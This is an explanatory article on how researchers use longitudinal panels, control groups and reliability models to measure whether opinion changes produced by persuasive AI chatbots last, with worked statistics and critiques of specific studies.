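# Measuring Lasting Opinion Change from Persuasive AI with Longitudinal Panels

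## Stated opinions, beliefs and what counts as lasting change

A longitudinal panel is a group of people who answer the same questions on two or more occasions, called waves. Researchers who study persuasion by artificial intelligence (AI) use panels to measure how much of an opinion change remains days or months after the conversation that produced it. Experiments have shown that a few minutes with a chatbot can change people's answers, but the change may not last, and it may not extend to the beliefs they act on.

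Suppose a city plans to charge drivers who enter the centre. Ruth, a resident, gives the plan a baseline rating of 40 on a scale from 0 (entirely against) to 100 (entirely in favour). She then spends ten minutes messaging a chatbot that argues for the charge, and afterwards she rates the plan at 53. Her stated opinion has risen by 13 points, which can be interpreted in three ways.

Her new answer may be temporary, in which case she would say 40 again next Thursday. The arguments are still fresh, she has not yet remembered her own objections, and she may feel it would be rude to give the same rating after such a patient explanation.

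It may be a lasting change in what she says. Three months later she still answers about 53, and she would tell her sister the same. Yet she votes for the councillor who wants to scrap the charge, and is pleased when he wins.

Or the lasting change may be in what she acts on. She signs the petition for the charge under her own name, gives money to the campaign and votes the other way.

Ruth answers 53 on the day of the conversation under all three readings, so even a carefully designed questionnaire that day cannot distinguish them. The readings can also combine. She might keep six of the 13 points and act on the change only when doing so is easy.

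### Opinion, attitude, belief and persuasion

The Chicago psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave usable definitions of "attitude" and "opinion" in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928). An attitude is everything a person feels and thinks about a topic, including fears and prejudices, and an opinion is "a verbal expression of attitude". Ruth's 53 is an opinion in this sense, and her attitude is whatever thoughts and feelings lie behind it. Thurstone cared about opinions only as signs of attitudes.

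Thurstone thought stated opinions were fallible signs of attitude, because people lie or soften what they say out of courtesy. He thought actions were no safer, since a politician may show warm hospitality to a man he dislikes and tell the truth only to a friend. Words and actions are both indices of an attitude, much as a thermometer reading is an index of a room's temperature, and an investigator can only infer the attitude from how well several indices agree. Thurstone added two warnings that apply to Ruth. Measuring the opinions a person endorses is not the same as predicting what that person will do. A shift between two measurements may also be error in the scale, so anyone who claims a change has to know how large that error is.

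"Belief" is narrower than "attitude". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) defines it roughly as the attitude people have when they take something to be the case. The object of a belief is a proposition, such as "the charge will cut traffic". A rating of the charge is instead a summary, so Ruth's 13-point change could come from a new belief about traffic, a softened dislike of the council, or both. Her 53 doesn't measure confidence either, since she may be quite certain that the plan deserves a 53. Philosophers commonly express confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and tie it to betting, so that someone who is 0.75 confident that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is.

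In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) note that social psychologists have traditionally written "attitude" where other cognitive scientists write "belief". They add that the usual reason for treating beliefs as one category is that they help produce action. A person who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true.

Persuasion is a change in someone's opinion, attitude or belief that another party causes by communicating with them. If Ruth's rating rises after the conversation because her bus was on time that morning, the chatbot has not persuaded her.

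### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief helps explain how Ruth could answer sincerely and still vote in a way that doesn't match her answer. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) begins with the notion of a disposition, a tendency to enter some state when some condition holds. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry. Schwitzgebel proposes that to believe something is to match closely enough a cluster of dispositions that people ordinarily associate with that belief.

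His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. A person who believes this will say so in the right circumstances, look in the fridge if she wants a beer, and be ready to offer one to a thirsty guest. She will also conclude that there is beer in the house, and be surprised if she finds none in the fridge. So the cluster includes reasoning and feeling as well as behaviour. No single item in it is necessary or sufficient. Even an inner feeling of assent is not sufficient, because people sometimes assent to what they do not understand, or deceive themselves.

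The corresponding cluster for Ruth would include rating the charge highly, defending it when her brother-in-law sneers at it, feeling annoyed to hear that the council has dropped it, wondering whether the next town should have one, and voting accordingly. A ten-minute conversation could change her rating without changing the rest.

A missing action does not always count against a belief. Joe may know that he has beer and offer none because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel excuses such a lapse when its cause is limited to particular circumstances and the rest of the cluster would show once those circumstances passed. If Ruth doesn't sign the petition because she never saw it, or because her employer is campaigning against the charge, her failure to sign is poor evidence about what she believes. It is better evidence if she reads the whole petition, has no reason to hold back, and still doesn't sign.

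Schwitzgebel's later paper *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes people who have some of the dispositions that go with a belief but lack others. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues with conviction that all races are equal. Yet her black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, their good essays surprise her, and her grading suffers. Kaipeng accepts the Stoic argument that death is not bad, but trembles on the battlefield. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month and understands at once that he must take another route, but he drives to the bridge on each of the next two mornings.

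None of them is lying. Schwitzgebel calls these cases "in-between". It is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes in equality or that she doesn't, and a careful description has to list the respects in which she does and those in which she doesn't. He writes that a person can reach a sincere and unhesitating judgement that "may fail to penetrate her entire dispositional structure". A persuasion experiment might produce something very like this without anyone noticing.

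Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben are invented, so they show only that such a split is conceivable. How often it occurs is an empirical question, though Jenson (2015) thinks psychological studies already show self-report and non-verbal behaviour diverging so widely that "belief" may not refer to anything real. Psychologists also have no settled account of when the two should agree. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) argues that earlier theories failed to explain when a particular belief influences behaviour.

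### The view that sincere judgement settles belief

Other philosophers would say that Juliet simply believes the races are equal. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, calls their position intellectualism and traces one version to Saul Kripke's principle that a normal speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler have defended the view for cases much like Juliet's. They attribute the conflicting reactions to something other than belief, such as habit or association. In Gendler's terms, Juliet's racist reactions are "aliefs", automatic responses that can run against what a person believes.

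The argument for this is that beliefs are supposed to track the truth, so they should respond to evidence. Juliet's considered view came from studying the research and would presumably change if the research changed, whereas her first-day impressions persist whatever she reads. Zimmerman adds that nobody would try to persuade an absent-minded man like Ben that the bridge is closed, because he already accepts it. Marley-Payne rejects the view, but in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* he identifies a related motive for it, which is that beliefs are intelligent states and only states involved in language and conscious thought seem sophisticated enough to qualify.

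Schwitzgebel replies that the contrast is exaggerated on both sides. Habits do respond to evidence. A man who starts parking in a new lot soon turns the right way when he leaves his office, sometimes immediately and without thinking. Considered judgements often resist evidence, and he suspects that Juliet's egalitarianism owes a lot to her liberal politics and would be slow to change if the data went against it. People also can and do remind Ben of the email and tell him it was stupid to think the bridge was open.

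The reply damages the argument because it removes the sharp distinction Gendler relies on. But it does not show that habits and judgements respond equally well to argument. That difference matters because a chatbot that gives reasons appeals to Ruth's judgement, so an intellectualist may fairly say that her considered rating should be the measure of whether it succeeded.

Schwitzgebel admits that some of the disagreement is about how to use the word "belief", and suggests calling the reflective endorsement "judgment". He also observes that people attribute beliefs both to report what someone would say and to predict what she will do. Usually the same attribution does both. If Ruth believes that class starts at two, she will say "two" and turn up at two. When what people say differs from what they do, a researcher who reports that a chatbot "changed beliefs" has to specify which she means.

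His wider theory is contested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind think of a belief as a representation held in the mind, and Moore and Botterill (2023) argue directly against his theory in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. But there can be in-between cases of belief even if his theory is wrong. A stored representation counts as a belief only if it is used in certain ways, such as in making inferences and plans, and it might be used in only some of those ways.

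### What each view implies for measurement

Intellectualists hold that Ruth's rating at a later wave measures her belief if the question is well phrased and she answers it honestly and after some thought. On this view, her vote reflects her habits or her weakness of will. The vote may matter a great deal to the city, but it doesn't discredit her rating, just as Kaipeng's trembling doesn't show that he isn't a Stoic. Researchers who accept this view should therefore focus on getting sincere, considered answers.

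On the dispositional account, the rating measures only one of the many dispositions that make up a belief. Signing a petition reflects another, and is no closer to being the belief itself. Researchers therefore need several measures and should report them side by side. If ratings kept half of their initial shift but petition signing never changed, a study should report both results, because a single verdict of "persuaded" or "not persuaded" would hide the difference.

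Rowbottom argues in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that confidence itself may be highly sensitive to context, which would be awkward for both. On this view, Kaipeng really is sure in his study and really is less sure under fire. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves nothing to say about a person's overall attitude while she is mowing the lawn and thinking of neither setting. Even so, if Rowbottom is right about some people, a follow-up survey with the same layout and slider may get the same answer of 53 because the setting is the same. Stability across waves would then be weaker evidence than it looks, unless the researchers also varied the setting.

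A *stated opinion* is what a person answers when asked, and an *action-guiding belief* is one that shows in what the person does. The distinction is useful whichever philosopher is right about belief. An intellectualist can read "action-guiding belief" as a label for habit without changing the measurement.

### Panels and random assignment

Most opinion polls question new people each time. Researchers can use them to learn whether a city as a whole has become more supportive of a charge, but they can learn little about persistence, which is whether the same people still hold the view they moved to. Suppose a large group starts at an average of 40, rises to 53 after talking to a chatbot, and stands at 46.5 three months later. Everyone may have lost half the gain, or half the group may have kept all 13 points while the other half went back to where they began. The average is the same in both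 cases, and because people start from different places, researchers could not distinguish the two by surveying a fresh sample of the group at three months. With a panel they can, at least roughly, because it records each person's answers over time. However, some people drop out of panels, and those who stay have seen the questions before.

A panel alone does not show what caused a change in opinion. Over three months, petrol prices may rise, the mayor may resign, or a neighbouring city may report cleaner air, and any of these could affect what people think of the charge. Comparing people who chose to talk to the chatbot with people who did not doesn't solve the problem, since those who chose to may have been more open to the charge from the start. Researchers can address both difficulties by randomly assigning people to either the persuasive conversation or a control conversation of similar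 length on a neutral subject. The two groups then differ only by chance in everything else, including the news they hear later, so the difference between their average opinions estimates the effect of the persuasion, known as the treatment effect.

Invented figures show how much depends on it:

| Average rating | Persuasion group | Control group | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 40 | – |
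| Right after the conversation | 53 | 41 | 12 points |
| Three months later | 49 | 45 | 4 points |

Measured against the control group, four of the 12 points lasted, or a third. Without that comparison, it would appear that nine of the persuasion group's 13 points had lasted, or about 69 per cent, but five of those nine came from whatever moved both groups.

With random assignment, researchers can estimate an average effect, but they cannot tell whether Ruth in particular was persuaded, because they cannot observe how she would have answered after the neutral chat. In practice, the three readings are therefore claims about groups.

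### Which observations bear on which reading

If the persuasion group still rates the charge higher than the control group does after three months, the effect was not merely momentary, at least on average. If the gap has closed, any lasting change in what people say is too small for the study to detect. A lasting change in what they act on is then also unlikely, though a habit could in principle outlast the opinion that started it.

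Only behaviour is direct evidence of whether people act on a changed opinion. It needs the same comparison between groups, because some residents would have signed the petition anyway. Timing matters as much as it does for ratings, since a signature collected five minutes after the chat may be just as momentary as the rating of 53. An action weeks later that requires money, effort or public exposure is stronger evidence of lasting change.

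Philosophers distinguish an occurrent belief, which is at the front of a person's mind, from a standing belief, which the person keeps while thinking of other things. A lasting change has to be a change in standing belief, but the rating Ruth gives straight after the conversation reflects whatever is at the front of her mind. What she remembers later helps show what lies behind her later answers. Being able to give the reasons that persuaded her is evidence of a standing belief. If she mainly remembers saying 53 last time, she may be repeating it to be consistent, and her steady answer is weaker evidence of lasting change.

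Forgetting is harder to interpret. Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, or conscious recollection, from implicit memory, which shows only in performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who memorises word pairs and two weeks later can recall hardly any of them but finds the forgotten ones easier to learn the second time. Ruth might likewise remember none of the chatbot's arguments and still find the next leaflet in favour of the charge a little more convincing than she would have before.

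## The panel experiment step by step

In a panel experiment on persuasion, researchers first ask participants for a baseline rating of their opinion, then randomly assign them to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. They ask for the rating again straight afterwards, and finally repeat the question weeks or months later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this sequence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to compare AI systems with human persuaders. Their experiments were on UK policy and had 4,055 participants, not counting the persuaders.

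### From the baseline to the last wave

Researchers measure each person's baseline opinion before random assignment, so the person's group cannot influence it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant one of ten policy stances and averaged three ratings, each from 0 to 100. Researchers must be able to repeat the question unchanged in later surveys. If Ruth asks about "the council's March proposal", the question will be out of date by the summer.

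Software then randomly assigned each participant to a group on arrival. Analysts should keep people in their assigned groups, whatever happens in the chat. If researchers drop participants who get bored with the chatbot and stop reading, the treated group ends up more patient on average than the control group, and the two no longer differ only by chance.

The persuasive conversations took a median of 14 minutes and lasted two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from the participant and one reply. People in the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Everyone then repeated the ratings. If researchers find no effect after three months, these immediate ratings show whether opinions changed at first and then reverted, or never changed.

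Researchers often debrief participants at this point by explaining the study to them, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did at the end of the first session in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. If a debrief tells Ruth that the chatbot had instructions to persuade her, she may discount what it said, and every later wave then measures the combined effect of the conversation and the debrief.

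In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the expert-persuader experiments, 2,782 people answered the same three items again for each issue they had discussed. The wording, scale and layout should stay the same. If researchers replaced the slider with five boxes, the change would affect both groups' answers, so much of its effect would cancel out when they subtracted one group's average from the other's. But a given difference might not mean the same thing on both scales, so they could no longer say what fraction of the original effect remained.

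### Why the control group converses too

A neutral AI chat of similar length gives the control group the same experience as the treated group, without the argument. If the control group did nothing between its two ratings, the groups would differ in more than persuasion, because treated participants have spent a quarter of an hour chatting with an AI. They may be tired, grateful or keen to finish, and some will have quit. The control group in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also had an AI conversation on a neutral topic.

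Political scientists faced the same problem when they sent canvassers door to door. In Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon's *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (2017), canvassers also visited control households, but talked about recycling. The comparison is fair if the same kinds of people take part in both conversations, the neutral conversation doesn't affect the opinion being studied, and the same kinds of people drop out afterwards. In a study of traffic charges, a chat about holidays probably meets these conditions, but one about air pollution would not.

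Ruth still spends her ten minutes thinking about the charge, while her counterpart in the control group thinks about something else, so some of the treatment effect could come from reflection alone. Researchers can check this by adding another group whose members write down their own views on the charge, though writing down a view may also harden it.

The control group must stay in the panel for as long as the treated group, because outside events and regression to the mean can change people's answers without any persuasion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) split its control participants by whether they began above or below 5 on the rating scale. Neither half moved significantly during the five-minute first session. By the follow-up, more than two weeks later, those who began above 5 had dropped significantly, though nobody had argued with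 them. This is regression to the mean, in which people who give an unusually high answer, partly by chance, tend to give a lower one next time. If the researchers had stopped questioning the control group on the first day, they could have mistaken the same drift among treated people for persuasion.

Researchers should not give the control group the persuasive conversation after collecting the immediate ratings, even though doing so might seem fair, because they would then have no untreated group to compare with the treated group at three months.

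### The effect and the retention ratio

Write T(t) for the treated group's average rating at wave t and C(t) for the control group's average at the same wave, with t = 0 for the immediate re-rating. The treatment effect is

E(t) = T(t) − C(t)

and the retention ratio is

R(t) = E(t) / E(0).

In the invented traffic charge example, the effect fell from 12 points to four, so the ratio at three months is about 33 per cent. The ratio exceeds 100 per cent if the effect grows, and it is negative if the treated group ends up below the control group.

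Researchers should calculate the immediate and later effects from the same people. Suppose the immediate effect was 12 points among all participants but nine among those who returned at three months, when the effect was four points. Dividing four by 12 gives 33 per cent, while dividing four by nine gives 44 per cent. Only the second figure measures how much of the effect the same people kept. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues limited their one-month estimate in the 2025 study to participants who answered on both occasions. This makes the two effects comparable, but it does not correct for different kinds of people dropping out of the two groups.

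### Adjusting for the baseline

Ruth began at 40, but her neighbours may have begun anywhere from 0 to 100. If the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) is 25 points, a two-point effect is hard to see. But most of the differences between people existed before anyone opened the chat, and the baseline recorded them.

Analysts remove them with a regression, a formula that predicts each person's later rating from the earlier one and from the group:

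later rating = a + b × baseline + effect × group + error,

where "group" is 1 for treated people and 0 for controls. How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between baseline and later ratings, which is 0 when the baseline tells analysts nothing about the later rating and 1 when it predicts it perfectly. The baseline accounts for a share ρ² of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), leaving 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.8 that is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The standard deviation that matters for the comparison falls from 25 points to 15.

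A simpler method is to subtract each person's baseline from the later rating and compare the average changes. In a randomised experiment this gives the right answer on average, but less precisely than regression. If ratings are equally spread at both waves, the variance of the change is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the ratings. At ρ = 0.8 this is 0.40, close to the 0.36 left after regression. At ρ = 0.5 it is 1, so subtraction doesn't improve precision, while regression still removes a quarter of the variance. Opinions measured months apart can easily correlate that weakly if the researchers ask only one question. In a canvassing experiment on abortion attitudes, Broockman and colleagues found an average correlation between waves of 0.5 for single questions and 0.9 for an index that combined several.

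### How many people to recruit

A researcher planning a panel has to decide how small an effect it should be able to detect. By convention, a result is significant at the 5 per cent level if a difference that large would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no true effect. Power is the chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real, and 80 per cent is a common target. For two groups of equal size, the number of completers needed in each (people who answer the later wave) is

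n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − ρ²) / E²,

where σ is the standard deviation and E the effect to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power.

With σ = 25 and ρ = 0.8, the top of the fraction is 2 × 7.84 × 625 × 0.36 = 3,528. Detecting an effect of 13 points takes 3,528/169, or about 21 completers per group. Detecting two points takes 3,528/4, or about 880. The effect is six and a half times smaller and the sample 42 times larger, because the effect enters the formula squared. A study of comfortable size for the day of the conversation can therefore be hopeless for a wave three months later. The correlation matters a good deal as well:

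| Correlation between baseline and later rating | Completers per group to detect 13 points | To detect 4 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline used | 58 | 610 | 2,450 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 460 | 1,840 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 220 | 880 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 120 | 470 |

To find how many people to recruit, the researcher divides the number of completers needed by the expected return rate. If 55 per cent come back, 880 completers per group require 1,600 recruits per group, or 3,200 for two groups. An experiment comparing four styles of argument with a control group needs five groups of at least that size, since the styles are likely to differ less from each other than from no persuasion.

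Extra waves can substitute for some of the extra people. Most economists who run randomised experiments use one baseline and one follow-up. In *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, McKenzie argues that this is unlikely to be the best design for noisy outcomes that are only weakly correlated over time, such as business profits. If opinion ratings correlate at 0.8 between every pair of waves, averaging two later ratings leaves 0.26 of the variance after baseline adjustment, compared with 0.36 for one. About 640 completers per group can then give the same precision as 880. The two later waves have to be close together, perhaps a week apart, because the average means little if the effect is still fading between them.

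### The Waterloo kidney-market study

Sheen's master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (University of Waterloo, 2025), shows how comparing treated people only with their own baselines can mislead. In Study 1, Americans who take paid online tasks rated legal trade in kidneys from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Sheen chose the subject because economists mostly favour such a market and the public mostly does not.

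The experiment then randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. Four groups talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which argued for legalisation in messages of up to 100 words and let the participant reply three times. Its arguments were utilitarian (a market would save lives), deontological (people have a right to decide about their own bodies), emotional (think of the patients waiting), or narrative (such as a story about Leila, a sick villager who cannot legally pay a willing donor). The control group instead wrote a paragraph explaining their own stance, which took about four minutes, as the chats did. All participants then answered some personality questions and rated the idea again. They were asked for the same rating after one, seven and 18 weeks.

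The control task accounts for the effects of reflecting on kidney markets and of answering twice, but it also allows the groups to differ in other ways. Sheen excluded 35 of the original 667 people for failing to engage properly with the chatbot, for instance by typing gibberish. As stated, this criterion could exclude only people who had a chatbot. Of the 632 who remained, 350 answered at 18 weeks.

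At that last wave the treated participants, with all four kinds of argument combined, averaged 4.27. The same people had averaged 3.95 at baseline, and the rise was significant (p = .012, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true one). The control group went from 3.61 to 3.57, which was not significant. Sheen took this as support for the hypothesis that the chatbot's effect would last 18 weeks. But the thesis also contains the direct comparison, between the change in the treated group and the change in the control group:

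| Wave | Participants | Treated change against control change |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 632 | p < .001 |
| 1 week | 499 | p = .014 |
| 7 weeks | 449 | p = .20 |
| 18 weeks | 350 | p = .15 |

The last two results are not significant. The treated group rose by 0.32 and the control group fell by 0.04, so the estimated effect at 18 weeks is 0.36 of a step on the nine-point scale, or 4.5 points out of 100. The reported test implies a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) of about −0.13 to 0.85 of a step. The test against baseline gave a more conclusive result because it ignored the uncertainty in the control group's change, and that group had shrunk to about 85 people.

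Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, show how often this reasoning goes wrong. They simulated 10,000 trials in which two groups of 30 improved by the same amount on average, so there was no treatment effect. In 37 per cent of the trials, one group's improvement was significant and the other's was not, which a researcher could misread as a treatment effect. Comparing the two groups directly, with adjustment for baseline, gave a false positive in under 5 per cent. If each group's test has power P, the chance that only one is significant is 2P(1 − P), which reaches 50 per cent when P is one half. One of their real examples is an "anti-ageing" cream that made headlines because wrinkles improved significantly with the cream and not with the placebo, though the difference between the two was not significant.

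These results don't show that the chatbot's effect had gone by 18 weeks. Right after the conversation, the treated groups had risen by a little under 0.6 of a step. Even if that whole rise had lasted, the direct comparison at 18 weeks would have had only about a 60% chance of finding a significant effect. Sheen also analysed the changes at all four waves together and found no significant narrowing of the gap between treated and control people. That analysis deserves little weight because it seems to treat each person's repeated answers as if they came from different people. The study was too small to rule out an effect that faded slowly or hardly at all.

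The thesis's more striking claim, that only narrative arguments still worked at seven weeks, depends on four separate tests against baseline. The p-value was .045 for narrative arguments, just under the conventional threshold, and .08 for utilitarian arguments. The changes were nearly the same size, at 0.22 standard deviations for narrative, 0.19 for utilitarian, 0.18 for emotional and 0.14 for deontological arguments. Sheen found no significant difference when testing whether the five groups had changed by different amounts (p = .77).

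Suppose all four arguments were equally effective, with an effect of the average size observed. Each test, on fewer than a hundred people, would then have roughly a 40 per cent chance of reaching significance. In about 85 per cent of such studies, some arguments would reach significance and others would not, and in about a third, exactly one argument would appear to have a lasting effect. By 18 weeks, even the narrative result was no longer significant (p = .055), and the result for the utilitarian arguments was similar (p = .06). Stories may well outlast other kinds of argument, but to show this Sheen would have had to compare the narrative group directly with the others and find a difference.

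### Putting an interval on the retention ratio

The retention ratio from the same study is imprecise. If we assume that the control group barely moved, we can treat the immediate effect as 0.57 of a step, and the 18-week estimate of 0.36 is 63 per cent of that. Dividing the ends of the 18-week confidence interval by 0.57 gives a range from about −20 to 150 per cent, which includes both an effect that vanished and one that grew by half.

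A large sample helps, but the ratio of the later effect to the immediate one is still imprecise when the later effect is small. For example, if the immediate effect is 13 points and the later one is two, then with 880 completers per group and the other figures used for the sample size, the later effect has a confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.4 points. The ratio is 15 per cent, with an interval of about 5 to 26 per cent.

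Dividing the ends of the interval in this way treats the immediate effect as if researchers knew it exactly. A better approximation, the delta method, allows for error in both effects. Broockman and colleagues apply it to a different ratio, the effect of assigning people to a canvass divided by the share whom canvassers actually reached. For retention it gives

Var(R) ≈ [Var(Eₜ) + R² × Var(E₀) − 2R × Cov(Eₜ, E₀)] / E₀²,

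where E₀ and Eₜ are the immediate and later effects, Var is the squared standard error of an estimate, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the errors in the two effects go together. They usually do, because the same people supply both. The interval is R plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of Var(R). When R is small, the terms containing it almost disappear, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the later effect.

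The delta method becomes unreliable when the immediate effect is small relative to its error, because tiny changes in a denominator near zero can change the ratio enormously. Fieller's method is safer in that case. It keeps every value of R for which Eₜ − R × E₀ does not differ significantly from zero. If the immediate effect is too uncertain, the interval may have no limits, which correctly reflects that uncertainty. Researchers can also use a bootstrap. They draw people at random from each group, with replacement, to form new groups of the original size, keeping each person's ratings from all waves together, and recalculate the ratio. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the ratios forms the interval. The bootstrap also gives erratic results if many of the redrawn samples have an immediate effect near zero.

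Comparing two retention ratios needs the same care. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems retained 14 per cent of their effect and human persuaders 5 per cent, but both estimates are too imprecise to establish that difference. The later effects were 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3) for AI and 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) for humans. Dividing those intervals by the immediate effects of 12.9 and 7.3 points gives roughly 3 to 26 per cent for AI and −15 to 26 per cent for humans. These ranges overlap heavily, and the researchers claimed only that AI had kept at least as large a share.

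## Separating lasting change from noise in the answers

Suppose Ruth never talks to the chatbot. She rates the traffic charge at 40 in March and 53 in April, and can't think of anything that changed her mind. Many people in any panel give answers that shift like this, so researchers need to know how much answers change without a chatbot before they attribute a change to one.

A person's answers can move a long way between waves even when their opinion stays the same. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* estimates that, on average, 76 per cent of the variation in answers to political issue questions is valid and 23 per cent is random error. Suppose ratings of the charge have a standard deviation of 25 points and a reliability of .75, meaning that three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between people. The random part of each answer then has a standard deviation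 of 12.5 points. For someone whose opinion stays the same, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 12.5 × √2, or about 18 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of these people will give a rating at least 13 points higher in the next wave, and as many will give one at least 13 points lower.

### The dispute over unstable answers

The American political scientist Philip Converse began the argument in 1964, using a panel of US voters questioned in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse also found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted less well.

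He concluded that a hard core of people had fixed opinions on each issue, while the rest had no opinion and answered more or less at random. By that reasoning, 13 in 20 implies a hard core of only six, since half of the other 14 would land on the same side by chance. One question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, fitted this model almost perfectly, but others fitted less well. Party loyalty was much steadier than opinion on any policy, so the same voters could evidently hold at least one stable political attitude.

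Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people's answers changed mainly because of flaws in the questions. A voter with a settled view of public housing still has to match it to a vague question and a few answer options, and may choose a different option next time. When Achen estimated this measurement error and removed it, the underlying opinions looked very stable. Better-informed people's answers also contained nearly as much error as everyone else's, which is hard to explain if the error comes from ignorance.

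Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder took a more direct approach in 2008, averaging the answers to many questions on the same subject so that random errors would cancel. If one question has a reliability of .5, the average of ten equally reliable questions has a reliability of 10 × .5 / (1 + 9 × .5), or .91. Their averages were far more stable than single answers. Sceptics can object that an average of ten questions about public spending may capture a general leaning, which a person could have without any opinion on a particular bill such as Ruth's charge.

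John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people carry a mixture of considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Ruth, for example, thinks about her asthma, the bus fares and her brother-in-law's shop. Suppose 40 per cent of her many thoughts favour the charge, five come to mind at random each time she is asked, and her rating is the percentage of those five that are favourable. Even if her overall mix of thoughts stays the same, she will answer 40 only about a third of the time and give the same rating twice in a row only about a quarter of the time.

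If Converse is right, some participants have no opinion for a chatbot to change, and their higher rating on the day may be little more than a cue they picked up. If Achen is right, better questions should remove most of the noise. Zaller and Feldman's account suggests that some noise will remain however good the questions are, and that a chatbot can raise Ruth's rating either by bringing favourable thoughts to mind for an afternoon or by giving her new ones that she keeps. Averaging makes the answers more stable under both Achen's account and Zaller and Feldman's, so its success doesn't show which is right.

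### Heise's three-wave method

A correlation of .70 between two waves could mean that everyone kept the same opinion but reported it with some error, or that everyone reported their opinion perfectly but some people changed theirs. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 how a third wave can separate error from real change. Random error lowers the correlation between any two waves by the same factor, however far apart they are, whereas real change accumulates and lowers it more over longer gaps.

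Write r12, r23 and r13 for the correlations between answers at each pair of waves, and s12 and s23 for the correlations between the true opinions behind them. Heise's model says that

r12 = reliability × s12

r23 = reliability × s23

r13 = reliability × s12 × s23.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13.

Stability, meaning the correlation between true opinions at waves 1 and 3, is r13 divided by the reliability:

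stability = r13² / (r12 × r23).

With correlations of .70, .70 and .65, reliability is .49/.65, or about .75, and stability is .4225/.49, or about .86. So the correlations fall short of 1 mostly because of noise, though people's true opinions did shift somewhat relative to one another.

In Converse's pattern, the oldest answers predict as well as the newer ones, so the formulas give a stability of exactly 1. Suppose every pair of waves correlates at .40. Heise's method would then imply that everyone has a fixed opinion and that the question has a reliability of .40. But on a question that divides people evenly, the same three correlations would appear if 40 per cent of people had fixed opinions and the rest guessed. The method cannot settle the dispute, because it assumes that everyone has a true opinion to measure.

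It also assumes that errors at one wave are unrelated to errors at the next, but people who remember their last answer may repeat it along with its error. *Two Path Analytic Models Of Test Retest Reliability*, an exposition of Heise's approach, warns that simple retest correlations may overstate reliability when the sessions are a few days apart and understate it when they are several months apart. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations with AI, the control group's before and after ratings correlated at .94 within a single session. This suggests that ratings are consistent within a day, but it is little evidence of how closely two ratings would agree if they were taken in different months.

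Small departures from the assumptions can change the results considerably:

| Invented case | r12 | r23 | r13 | Estimated reliability | Estimated stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | .70 | .70 | .65 | .75 | .86 |
| Memory of the last answer adds .05 to neighbouring correlations | .75 | .75 | .65 | .87 | .75 |
| Chance raises the longest correlation | .70 | .70 | .72 | .68 | 1.06 |

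The last stability estimate is impossible, since no correlation exceeds 1, and small samples produce such results fairly often.

Reliability must also be the same at every wave. If it isn't, the first formula gives the reliability of the middle wave only. If people answer more carelessly the first time, so that reliability is .60 at the first wave and .75 after that, the second formula will understate stability by about 11 per cent.

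The model's most awkward assumption for persuasion research is that opinions at wave 1 affect those at wave 3 only through wave 2. If a chatbot truly changes Ruth's opinion at wave 2, but she returns to her old view by wave 3, her first opinion predicts her third better than her second does. The model doesn't allow for this, so it treats her temporary change as error. Armor criticized models of reliability over time more generally, because they may treat some kinds of true change as error. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by estimating reliability in the control group, where no chatbot has tried to persuade anyone.

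Finally, correlations depend only on where people stand relative to one another. If everyone became five points more favourable, stability would still be 1.

### Whether changes persist or revert

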